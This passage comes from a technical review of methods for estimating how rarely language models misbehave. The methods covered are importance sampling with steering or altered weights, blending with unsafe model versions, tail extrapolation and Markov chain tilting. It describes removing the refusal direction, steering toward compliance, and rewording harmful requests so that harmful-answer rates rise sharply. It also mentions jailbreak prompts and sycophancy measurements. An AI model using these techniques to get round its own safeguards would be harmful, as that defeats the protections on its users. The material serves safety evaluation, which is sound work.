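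Angell and colleagues also excluded from the comparison every request with no hits among the 10,000 direct draws, which removed most of the benchmark for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B. This exclusion can make the reference values too high for the requests that remain. A request with μ = 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of getting a hit, and if it does, its reference value is at least 10⁻⁴, ten times too high. A perfect estimator would then appear to be at least ten times too low.

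The excluded requests could also have been used to check the weighted estimates. With no hits in 10,000 draws, the 95% upper bound on μ is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, so a weighted estimate of 10⁻² for such a request would almost certainly be wrong. Any such error goes undetected when these requests are left out.

### Estimates too small to check

For one request, the estimated probability for Phi-4 was 5.0 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, direct sampling would need about 200 billion draws to expect one hit. Getting no hits in 10,000 draws would not distinguish this probability from 10⁻⁶.

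High estimates are more trustworthy than low ones. An importance sampling estimate is never negative and its average is μ, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it exceeds c · μ is at most 1/c. For example, at most one run in a hundred gives an estimate more than a hundred times too high. There is no such limit on low estimates, which can occur in nearly every run if the proposal rarely produces the harmful answers that Phi-4 is most likely to give. An estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² may mean that Phi-4 almost never complies, or that the steered model complied in words that Phi-4 would hardly ever use.

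Liu and colleagues later found that this method had average errors of 31% to 129% on three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B for which direct sampling produced enough hits for comparison.

### Sycophancy and hallucination

Angell and colleagues also applied the method to harmless but leading questions, 20 that could prompt flattering agreement and 20 that could prompt made-up facts. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait being tested and for coherence, and an answer counted as a hit if both scores were at least 50. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish, which strong steering can produce.

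The steering vector came from the models' own answers under two system prompts, one encouraging the trait and the other asking for ordinary helpfulness. The judge filtered the answers so that those in the first set showed the trait and those in the second didn't. The vector was the difference between the two sets' average activations. It was added at one layer, which the search chose along with the other settings.

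Weighted sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two traits. But the reference value again came from 10,000 direct draws, and Angell and colleagues say they chose datasets where misbehaviour was common enough to measure this way. The results support the method for moderately rare traits, but its accuracy is untested on ordinary questions, where sycophancy might be far rarer.

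### Extrapolating without weights

Steering can also help estimate a rate without importance weights. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version with its refusal direction removed. They measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend the line to estimate the unmodified model's rate.

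From 200 harmful prompts, they took those that produced no compliant responses in 100 direct draws and tried to predict which would produce some in 100,000. Their method ranked the prompts as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many draws, and better than importance sampling. However, their importance sampling drew only from the version of the model with refusal fully removed, without tuned strength, mixing or switching, so the result doesn't show how well Angell and colleagues' method would have performed. A good ranking also doesn't require accurate frequencies, because estimates that are all a hundred times too low give the same ranking. The extrapolation is unbiased only if the line stays straight beyond the measured range, an assumption that importance weights don't require.

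### Rewording a request

Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a chat model from xAI, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For the request with the estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² on Phi-4, the most harmful rewording had an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻³. For another request, the estimate on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45.

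The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate, so these rises need an independent check. Angell and colleagues made 100 direct draws for each of 100 requests, using both the original wording and the rewording with the highest estimate. The rises also appeared in these fresh draws, so luck in the original estimates can't explain them. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

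A few wordings can account for most of the risk. If 24 wordings each have a probability of 10⁻⁶ and one has 10⁻², the average is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, 400 times the typical value.

### From single requests to a deployment

If F(τ) is the share of requests whose event probability is at most τ, and n deployment requests come independently from the same source, then

P(at least one request has μ > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

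If one request in 1,000 has an event probability above 0.01, a deployment of 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of including at least one such request. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and closely predicted the highest values among the other 70%.

The test was easier than a real deployment, though, because they split the rewordings at random, which left versions of nearly every original request in both the evaluation and deployment sets. Keeping all versions of a request in the same set would have been a stricter test. The estimated F also assigns zero probability to values above the highest in the evaluation set. If all values are distinct, a random 30/70 split puts the highest overall value in the deployment set 70% of the time.

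Going beyond the observed maximum requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, which extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, can supply. Angell and colleagues cite the theory but use only the observed distribution. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had earlier used it to extrapolate. They convert each request's event probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that the share S(ψ) of requests scoring above ψ eventually follows

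log S(ψ) = Aψ + B, with A negative

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to rarer requests. Under this assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p for the riskiest one by the same factor. Suppose one request in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log p falls by a third with each tenfold increase, so the riskiest request in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.002, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 0.017.

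Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. Measuring p by repeated sampling took too much compute for most of the work, so they used proxies. One was the probability of a single fixed sentence containing the harmful information, and another was the probability of one key word after the words leading up to it. The model can compute either in one pass, but the first excludes other wordings of the same information, and the second applies only if the model has already written the words before the key word.

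They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation requests to forecast the highest probability of a fixed sentence among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. In 72% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts remained accurate in a smaller test, where they sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and counted those containing the key word.

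Jones and colleagues suggested using importance sampling to make such measurements with less computation. Angell and colleagues provide a way to do this, but they didn't combine their estimates with the fitted line. The two methods should work well together, since the line uses only the ten highest values and weighted estimates are most reliable when they are high. However, a risky request whose estimate is far too low would be wrongly left out of the top ten.

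Better estimates can't make up for an evaluation set that lacks the riskiest kinds of request. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum distinguish random noise in the highest scores from bends in the tail and from rare kinds of input missing from the evaluation set. Missing inputs always push the forecast down. If one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that defeats the model's training, an evaluation set of 1,000 prompts will probably contain no such prompt, and the fitted line will describe only the other prompts.

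## Importance sampling with altered model weights

Steering a model's activations works for refusal because refusal has a direction that an evaluator can find, but most events have no known direction. Yang and colleagues instead use gradient descent, the method used to train language models, to find small changes to the target model's weights that make the event common. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, needs no examples of the event, but it does need a formula for working out, on ordinary text, which changes would make the event more likely.

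### Training the proposal

The proposal is a copy of the target model with weights θ + δ instead of θ. Changing the weights by δ alters the next-token probabilities after every prefix, which gives the proposal much more freedom than one steering vector would. Yang and colleagues use LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. In early tests, changing all the weights performed about as well but took more compute.

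Each of the 300 training steps works as follows:

1. Draw 128 texts from the current proposal.
2. For each text, compute a surrogate S, which is higher when the event is more likely, and a penalty R for departing from the target model.
3. Change δ in the direction that raises the average of S − λR.
4. Adjust the penalty's strength λ using the batch's importance weights.

The evaluator then freezes the proposal, draws fresh texts and weights them as usual. Both models give every token some probability, so the estimate is unbiased even if the proposal was trained badly.

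The surrogate replaces the yes-or-no event as the training signal. At μ = 10⁻⁸, training starts with batches that almost certainly contain no hits, so the event itself would score every text as zero. For the event that a token v appears somewhere in a text of L tokens, the surrogate is

S = (1/L) · Σ log q(v | text so far), summed over the L positions

The model gives v a probability at every position even if it never writes v, so every text provides a gradient. The logarithm also helps because doubling the probability of v adds the same amount to S wherever it happens, just as the perfect proposal raises the probability of every output in the event by the same factor.

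### Recall and precision

A surrogate doesn't have to match the event exactly. Yang and colleagues describe mismatches with two terms from information retrieval. Recall, the only essential one, is the share of the event that the surrogate scores highly. Precision is the share of highly scored texts that belong to the event.

The agent that deletes important data needs both elevated permissions and a delete command, and it is much easier to write a surrogate for the command alone. Suppose μ is 10⁻⁸, and the trained proposal issues the command in every draw but has the permissions in only one draw in a hundred. If it produces outputs within the event in the same proportions as the original model, its relative variance is 99. A 10% error then takes 9,900 draws, compared with ten billion for direct sampling, even though the surrogate's precision is only 1%.

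Poor recall harms the estimate more. Suppose two commands can delete the data, each accounting for half of μ, and the surrogate rewards only one of them. Training makes that command common and may make the other, say, ten times rarer than under the target model. In almost every run of 9,900 draws, the unrewarded command never deletes anything and the estimate is half the true value. The penalty, which Yang and colleagues call the regularizer, limits how far the proposal can drift, but it can't recover outputs that the surrogate doesn't reward.

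In a small test of such mismatches, they trained a proposal to produce the token "connect" and used it to estimate the probability of other events. The error grew when the event allowed alternative tokens, which lowers the surrogate's recall, and when the event required additional tokens, which lowers the surrogate's precision. They call these results preliminary.

### Why the penalty uses reverse KL

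Given the variance split in the first section, an obvious penalty is χ², the mismatch between the proposal and the target model inside the event. But χ² is hard to measure because the only samples available during training come from the proposal, and the largest contributions to χ² come from outputs that the proposal hardly ever produces.

Yang and colleagues use the reverse KL divergence instead. With P and Q again standing for the target model's and the proposal's shares inside the event, it is

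KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) · log(Q(y)/P(y))

Like χ², it is zero only when the shares agree. The event AAAA or BBBB from the first section shows the difference. The proposal there raises A to 0.5 and makes BBBB about ten times too rare, and a typical batch has 100 hits, all of them AAAA. Averaging each formula over those hits, with the true shares filled in, gives:

| Divergence | True value | Value from the typical batch |
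|---|---|---|
| χ² | about 1,640 | 0.25 |
| Reverse KL | 0.692 | 0.693 |

The batch gives the reverse KL almost exactly but misses nearly all of χ². The reverse KL is easy to measure here because it hardly depends on the missing output. It would still be about 0.69 if BBBB were a billion times too rare. The penalty therefore discourages the proposal from concentrating on a few outputs, but it doesn't measure how badly the proposal undersamples the others. Yang and colleagues also note that the penalty does not guarantee coverage of the whole event.

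Early batches may contain no hits at all, so they apply the penalty to every text, whether or not the event occurs:

R = Σ KL(q ‖ p) between the two models' next-token distributions, summed over the positions in the text

This quantity uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one drawn. Its average over the proposal's texts is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of whole texts. Some of that divergence is unavoidable when making the event common. Raising an event from 10⁻⁸ to 30% of draws requires at least 4.9 nats (units of natural logarithm), even if texts inside the event keep their original relative probabilities.

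Yang and colleagues also tried other penalties. A per-token version of χ² made the hits' weights span many more orders of magnitude. Forward KL, measured on the target model's texts, failed because those texts almost never contain the event. Penalising only the hits left the early steps uncontrolled. But forward KL between next-token distributions worked about as well as reverse KL when measured on the proposal's texts. For a profanity event, its pooled estimate was 0.94μ, against 0.98μ for reverse KL. The source of the texts may therefore matter more than the direction of the divergence.

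### Setting the strength during training

If λ is too small, the proposal collapses onto a few outputs and the estimates come out far too low. If λ is too large, the event stays rare. The best value differs between events and changes during training, so the program updates λ after every batch:

new λ = λ · exp(0.01 · (target − observed effective sample size))

Both quantities are fractions of the number of draws included. While fewer than 10% of the draws are hits, the program includes the whole batch and uses a target of 0.005. After that, it includes only the hits and uses a target of 0.1. The program strengthens the penalty when the weights are more uneven than the target allows and relaxes it when they are more even.

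With these settings, the penalty strength starts at 10, and over 300 steps the rule can raise it to at most about 13.5 but can lower it to about 0.5. Training therefore starts with a strong penalty and relaxes it as far as the observed weights allow.

The rule depends on a measure that can't detect missing outputs, as the first section showed. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the measure as coarse feedback and keep it out of the objective they optimise with gradients.

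### Events with known probabilities

The test covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2. In 246 events, a particular token had to appear in a story of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Another 63 required a simple word-counting classifier to rate the text's profanity above some threshold. The last ten required three given tokens to appear, in a fixed order for five events and in any order for the other five. The rarest event had a probability of about 10⁻⁹.

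Yang and colleagues could check such small probabilities because a token event doesn't have to occur for its probability to be measured. They drew ordinary texts and added up, at each position, the probability of the token, stopping if it appeared:

Σ p(v | text so far), over the positions before which v has not appeared

The average of this sum is exactly μ. Like Boyd and colleagues' mask weights, it uses the model's probability for a token instead of a random draw. One set of 1,024,000 texts gives a value for every token in the vocabulary. The standard error was 0.74% for the rarest 50-token event on GPT-2 Small and 1.32% for the rarest event on Gemma-2. For the rarest three-token and profanity events, the standard errors were about 4% to 18%.

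These reference values can also be too low if the sampled texts miss a rare prefix that can lead to the token. Suppose a prefix occurs once in ten million texts, and the token follows it one time in ten. This prefix adds 10⁻⁸ to μ, more than the entire reference value for the rarest events, but a sample of a million texts would miss it about 90% of the time. The standard error would not account for the omission because it is computed from the same texts.

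The reference method is also a very good estimator. Its 0.74% standard error implies that it would need only about 5,600 ordinary texts, and no training, to reach a 10% error on that event. An evaluator who wanted to know how often a token appears would therefore have no reason to use Iterative Unalignment. The token events are used to test a method meant for events that have no such efficient alternative, and the savings below are relative to direct sampling.

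### Measuring error in orders of magnitude

Mean squared relative error, a common measure of accuracy, works badly here. An underestimate has a squared relative error of at most 1, while an estimate 100 times the true value has a squared relative error of 9,801. A method that nearly always returns almost zero can therefore score well if its rare, huge overestimates don't occur in the test. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the event with the worst estimates showed the largest improvement on this measure.

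They instead use the quantile log error, the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)| over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true value μ. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

A factor of ten is a loose standard. Direct sampling meets it with about 3/μ draws, just enough to get at least one hit in 95% of runs. The table compares the compute needed to meet this standard, averaged over ten token events on GPT-2 Small at each length, all with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The times are for one A100 GPU.

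| Tokens per text | Direct draws | Steered draws | Direct time | Steered time, with training | Saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87 million | 349 | 4.7 days | 4 minutes | 1,750× |
| 30 | 77 million | 255 | 12.4 days | 11 minutes | 1,660× |
| 50 | 92 million | 1,103 | 24.5 days | 37 minutes | 949× |

The speedup stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy level Yang and colleagues plotted, the strictest of which required estimates to be within a factor of about three. When the steered draws weren't accurate enough, the team added simulated direct draws, so the speedups at the stricter levels are partly modelled.

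Training takes the same time however common the event is, so the method loses to direct sampling on common events. The results for three tokens in a fixed order, within ten tokens, show the change:

| Tokens, in order | μ | Saving in draws | Saving in time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 12× | 0.017× |
| the, was, people | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 113× | 0.42× |
| a, the, king | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 388× | 1.4× |
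| the, was, connect | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090× | 35× |

For these events, the method breaks even at a probability of about one in 23,000. When the tokens could come in any order, the largest savings were only 196-fold in draws and 11-fold in time, because the proposal has to produce each ordering in proportion to its probability.

### What the errors mean for a user

With 128 draws per estimate, the quantile log error averaged 1.17, a factor of about 15, over the 60 GPT-2 token events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷. For a typical event of this kind, an estimate of 10⁻⁸ is therefore compatible with true values from about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and about one estimate in twenty is off by more than a factor of 15. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that range corresponds to about 2 to 370 occurrences a day. This is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-billion problem,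 but not to show that a change to the model halved the rate. By comparison, 128 direct draws in which the output never occurred would only show that its rate is below about 2%.

The size of the error also suggests that the weights looked better than they were. The training target was an effective sample size of 0.1 per hit, which corresponds to a χ² of 9. If the hits had really met that target, then with 30% of draws in the event, 128 draws would give a relative standard error of about 50%, and errors of a factor of 15 should be very unusual. Many proposals probably neglected parts of the event that seldom appeared in a batch.

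Users can't measure the quantile log error for their own events, because that requires knowing μ. They can repeat the final sampling and look at the spread of the estimates, but a proposal that no longer covers half the event will give similar low estimates each time. Training several proposals from different random starts, or with different surrogates, would be a better check, though all the proposals could miss the same outputs.

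### Comparisons with other methods

To test whether changing the weights was worthwhile, Yang and colleagues trained two simpler proposals with the same surrogate and penalty. One added a single vector to the activations after every layer, and the other added one to the logits, the output scores from which the model computes token probabilities. Both lost more of their advantage than the full method did as the accuracy requirement tightened. On Gemma-2's profanity events, the version with altered logits did worse than direct sampling at the stricter levels.

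They also replaced the gradients with a cross-entropy search, which tries many random steering vectors and moves towards those whose texts score highest. This gave substantial savings on ten-token texts at some accuracy levels, but none on 50-token texts. A classical version, which trains the model on the highest-scoring texts using importance weights, barely changed the event rate. For two events with probabilities near 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, its trained proposal produced one hit per event in 64,000 draws.

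Twisted SMC did slightly worse than direct sampling on ten token events, with an average efficiency of 0.87. This was a weak version of the method with no learned twist, and it used the surrogate, computed over two tokens of look-ahead, only to decide which particles to copy. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit came from using the twist to choose tokens. Yang and colleagues left out both learned twists and Angell and colleagues' activation steering because these methods need examples of the event.

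The last comparison was with Dorman and colleagues' Markov chain method, which had 1.38 times the compute. Each row gives one estimate per method for a word fragment appearing in ten tokens:

| Token | Reference μ | Hit rate of altered model | Its estimate | Markov chain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 62% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 17% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
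| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 31% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 35% | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 26% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The two methods did equally well on the two most common tokens, but the Markov chains never found events with probability below 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues used the same range of steering strengths for every token and didn't tune it, so stronger steering might have found some of the rarer tokens.

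All of these tests used surrogates that fitted the event closely. For a real failure, someone has to design the surrogate, and there is no reference probability to test it against. Yang and colleagues say the main obstacle to further testing is the lack of realistic events with known probabilities. They also expect the weights to be harder to control in larger models. On ten-token texts, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many draws as GPT-2 Small for the same accuracy.

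### Extrapolating from blended models

The extrapolation that Pernice and Aranguri proposed in a forum post in May 2026, described in the previous section, also relies on an altered model. It blends the target model's logits with those of a less safe version:

blended logits = α · (target's logits) + (1 − α) · (unsafe version's logits)

At α = 1 the blend is the target model. The technique is close to one in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, which exaggerates the difference between two models to expose rare behaviour. Pernice and Aranguri turn it into an estimate:

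1. Starting near the target, at α = 0.95, move towards the unsafe version in steps of 0.05, with ten draws at each step, until at least half the answers comply with the harmful request.
2. Move back towards the target, now with up to 100 draws at each step, until a step has no compliant answers.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

The claimed saving in draws is up to 30-fold, or 20-fold without the quick search in step 1. It applies to ranking prompts, not to the accuracy of the estimated rates.

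The method needs no importance weights because it assumes that the logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line all the way to the target. For an output of a single token, it is possible to work out when that holds. Let t = 1 − α be the unsafe version's share, and let d(u) be the log of token u's probability under the unsafe version minus its log probability under the target. The blend gives u a probability proportional to p(u) · e^(t·d(u)), so

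log rate = log Σ p(u) e^(t·d(u)) over the event − log Σ p(u) e^(t·d(u)) over all tokens

Differentiating twice gives the curvature of the line:

curvature = (variance of d within the event) − (variance of d over all tokens)

Both variances are computed under the blended model. The line is straight only if they cancel, which is not guaranteed. If blending affects some failing tokens very differently from others, the curvature is positive and the extrapolated rate is too low. If it affects the failing tokens similarly but the other tokens unevenly, the curvature is negative and the extrapolated rate is too high.

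For example, suppose the target model complies in one wording with probability 10⁻⁶ and in another with probability 4 × 10⁻⁶. The unsafe version uses the first wording half the time and the second no more often than the target does. In every blend where compliance is common, only the first wording appears, so the line extrapolates to about 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the true value. Importance sampling from those blends would usually give the same wrong answer, but with enough draws the second wording would eventually appear and the estimate would approach the true value. Fitting the line to more draws from the same blends would only reduce the random error around the wrong value.

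### Both estimates from the same draws

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compared extrapolation and reweighting directly. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to write secure code, and estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. Their blends reverse the changes made by fine-tuning and continue past the original model in the same direction.

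Labelled draws from one blend are enough, because the failures among them can also be used to estimate the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm can be estimated by averaging, over the failures drawn, how fast each one's log probability changes with the blend. The program can compute this from the token probabilities it already has. To choose the blend, it first measures how far each candidate has moved from the original model, without labelling any outputs. In the paper's running example, 1,024 draws from the chosen blend contained 124 failures.

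Of 41 extrapolated rates, 37 were within a factor of three of an independent direct count. When the task was to complete a short expression, which could fail in only one way, reweighting the same draws was about as accurate. When the task was to write a whole function, the results depended on whether the blend produced the same failing programs as the target. In this selection from the twelve function-writing cases, overlap is the share of the target's observed failures whose program also appeared among the blend's failures:

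| Direct rate | Overlap | Extrapolated ÷ direct | Reweighted ÷ direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

When overlap was high, reweighting was more accurate, and extrapolation tended to overestimate the rate. When overlap was low, reweighting usually gave estimates that were far too low. The second row was an exception, where its estimate was 11 times too high because the batch included a rare failure with a very large weight. Extrapolation did better in these low-overlap cases, but its estimate in the third row was also too low, by a factor of about eight.

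The direct counts are rough, since the second row is based on five failures and the third on eight. The rates also go down only to about 10⁻⁵, so the straight line has not been checked in the range where Yang and colleagues tested reweighting.

An evaluator can't choose between the methods by checking the overlap, because the check requires a collection of the target model's own failures. Reichherzer and colleagues report the extrapolated rate and use the reweighted one as a cross-check. A large gap between the two rates means at least one is wrong, but in the third row both were far too low.

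## Markov chain sampling from a tilted distribution

The methods described so far generate each text from first token to last, so they have to steer it before the finished text can be scored. Dorman and colleagues instead start with a finished text and revise it thousands of times, using an acceptance rule that favours high scores. They adapted the method from statistical physics and computational chemistry. It requires a score that a program can compute for any finished text, but no training or changes to the model.

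### The tilted distribution

Let s(y) be the score of output y, such as how hard it is to read. The tilted distribution multiplies each output's probability by an exponential of its score:

p_β(y) = p(y) · e^(β·s(y)) / Z(β)

The normalizing constant Z(β) makes the probabilities sum to one and equals the average of e^(β·s) over the target model's outputs. At β = 0 the tilted distribution is the target model. A positive β favours high scores and a negative β favours low ones (Dorman and colleagues use the opposite sign). At β = 0.5, if one output scores ten points more than another, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e⁵, or about 148.

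Tilting preserves the relative probabilities that the target model assigns to outputs with the same score, so it preserves coverage among them exactly. Changing activations or weights doesn't guarantee this. Sampling from the tilted distribution is difficult because choosing the next token correctly requires averaging e^(β·s) over every possible continuation, which also makes the perfect proposal impractical.

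### Transition path sampling

Dorman and colleagues avoid that calculation with a Markov chain, a sequence of texts in which each one is a random revision of the last. Their version, transition path sampling, works as follows:

1. Start with an ordinary output of the target model.
2. Pick a random position in the text, with every position equally likely, and discard everything after it.
3. Have the target model write a new ending.
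4. Score the new text. Accept it if its score is at least as favourable as the old one, and otherwise accept it with probability e^(β·(new score − old score)).
5. After a rejection, keep the old text and count it again as a sample. Return to step 2.

Dorman and colleagues' conference slides give an example that starts from the prompt "The sky is" and tilts towards difficult text. The first revision raises the readability score from −3.86 to 2.26, so the chain accepts it. The next revision would lower the score to 0.91, and its acceptance probability is 0.87, which corresponds to β of about 0.1. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.94, which is above 0.87, so it keeps the old text.

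The acceptance rule contains no model probabilities, although the tilted distribution does. To see why, start from the general Metropolis–Hastings rule, which accepts a revision with probability r, or with certainty if r exceeds 1:

r = [p_β(new) · chance of proposing old from new] / [p_β(old) · chance of proposing new from old]

Both texts share the beginning b up to the cut. The target model's probability for each text is p(b) times its probability for the ending. The ratio of tilted probabilities is therefore

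[p(new ending | b) / p(old ending | b)] · e^(β·(new score − old score))

Since the target model also writes the endings, the ratio of the proposal probabilities is p(old ending | b) / p(new ending | b). Multiplying this by the ratio of the tilted probabilities, in which Z(β) has already cancelled, cancels every model probability. If the texts have the same length, only the exponential remains. Otherwise, there is also a factor of the old length divided by the new, because a given cut is less likely in a longer text.

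An evaluator can therefore use an interface that returns only text, if it lets the model continue a partial answer. The deployed sampling settings need no separate correction, since the model uses them to write every ending. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smaller model, a fine-tuned model or a jailbreak prompt to produce endings that the chain accepts more often. The probabilities then no longer cancel, so the evaluator needs them from both the target model and the new source of endings.

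Dorman and colleagues' printed algorithm always cuts after at least one generated token, so a chain can never change the first one. This probably matters little in their main experiment, where the prompt ends partway through the word "rhinoceros". With a more open prompt, the algorithm should also allow a cut before the first token.

### Combining several tilts

A strong tilt produces many extreme texts, but estimating how often they occur without the tilt requires Z(β). A single strongly tilted run can't estimate Z(β) well, because Z(β) depends on how common extreme texts are relative to ordinary ones, and the chain rarely visits ordinary ones. Dorman and colleagues therefore run a series of tilts from mild to strong and pool the samples with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), which Shirts and Chodera (2008) introduced in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple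 equilibrium states*.

Shirts (2017) gives a simpler account in *Reweighting from the mixture distribution*. If run k contributes Nₖ of the N samples, the whole pool behaves like a sample from the mixture

p_mix(y) = Σ (Nₖ/N) · p_βₖ(y), summed over the runs

Ordinary importance sampling then applies, with the mixture as the proposal. The target model's probability again appears above and below the line and cancels, so sample n, with score sₙ, gets the weight

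Wₙ = p(yₙ) / (N · p_mix(yₙ)) = 1 / Σ [Nₖ · e^(βₖ·sₙ) / Zₖ], summed over the runs

The weight depends only on the score. An evaluator could lose the record of which run produced each text and still get the same answer. (Dorman and colleagues print the mixture share as 1/Nₖ, but Shirts's derivation gives Nₖ/N.)

The constants Zₖ are still unknown, but each is an average over the target model's outputs, so the same weights can estimate it:

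Zⱼ = Σ Wₙ · e^(βⱼ·sₙ), summed over all samples, with one equation for each run j

Every Wₙ depends on all the constants, so the program starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. The equations determine the constants only up to a common factor. Including an untilted run determines that factor, because Z is exactly 1 when β = 0. The estimate of μ for any event is then the sum of Wₙ over the samples in the event. Computing this sum for each range of scores and dividing by the width of the range gives a histogram of scores under the untilted model.

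For example, suppose an output can score 0, 1 or 2, and a tilt multiplies its probability by 100 for each point. The table shows the rounded expected counts for 1,000 untilted and 2,990 tilted draws, assuming the draws are independent.

| Score | True probability | Untilted draws | Tilted draws | Weight per text | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9899 | 990 | 990 | 0.0005 | 0.990 |
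| 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001 |

The estimate of the tilted run's constant starts at a guess of 1 and rises to 2.34, 2.78 and 2.92 in successive rounds before settling at the correct value of about 2.99. The pool then gives the right probability for a score of 2, although no untilted draw had that score.

This works because both runs contain texts with scores of 0 and 1. If the tilt multiplied probabilities by a million per point, nearly every tilted draw would score 2, and without shared scores the data could not determine Z. *Understanding the Sources of Error in MBAR through Asymptotic Analysis* (Li, Van Koten and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition that overlaps must link all the runs, directly or through other runs. Dorman and colleagues measure the overlap between neighbouring tilts on a scale from 0 to 1 and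 treat 0.03 as the minimum.

### The TinyStories experiment

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on an 8-million-parameter TinyStories model. Every completion was 100 tokens long and continued the prompt "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc". They studied two scores. One was the automated readability index, which estimates the reading level a text requires:

4.71 · (characters per word) + 0.5 · (words per sentence) − 21.43

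The readability score was capped at 15, just above university level. The other score was the logarithm of the completion's probability. Computing it requires token probabilities, while scores like readability can be computed from the text alone.

For each score, they used ten tilts towards high values and ten towards low ones. Each chain ran for 40,000 steps at the mildest tilt, then moved to the next tilt, starting from its current text. The sample counts imply ten chains in each direction, or about 8 million texts in total. Each step rewrites half the text on average, so the chains generated about 4 × 10⁸ tokens. They added 200,000 direct draws for the untilted run. For comparison, they also made 4.2 million direct draws, which used about the same number of tokens as the chains.

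They discarded the first tenth of each chain's samples, because a chain takes time to settle. They then applied the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the spread between chains' average scores with the spread within chains and is close to 1 when the chains give similar results. They dropped every tilt with a value of 1.1 or more, which left about 7 million samples.

Successive texts in a chain share much of their wording, so error bars have to account for correlation. Li and colleagues point out that MBAR has the lowest possible error only for independent samples, and that the usual formula underestimates the error for correlated ones. If 1,000 successive texts are equivalent to one independent draw, the 360,000 samples left at each tilt are equivalent to only 360. *Constrained dynamics of localized excitations causes a non-equilibrium phase transition* (2011), a physics paper that used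 MBAR on simulated trajectories, kept only every thousandth trajectory for this reason. Dorman and colleagues instead used a bootstrap, resampling whole chains with replacement and repeating the entire analysis 100 times to get 96% intervals.

The pooled histograms reached densities orders of magnitude below what direct sampling could measure. The readability of the direct draws stayed within the range of the training stories, while that of the tilted chains went well beyond it. The most extreme texts were often repetitive. In one, a friend of the rhinoceros had a name that repeated "ru" for dozens of syllables. The model gave some such texts a high probability, even though nothing similar appeared in its training data.

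In the tails, the pooled estimates had much narrower intervals, relative to their size, than the direct ones. But many tail ranges contained no direct hits, so there was no direct estimate to divide by. Dorman and colleagues instead divided by half the smallest nonzero direct value in one comparison and by the MBAR estimate in another. The second comparison assumes that the MBAR estimate is right.

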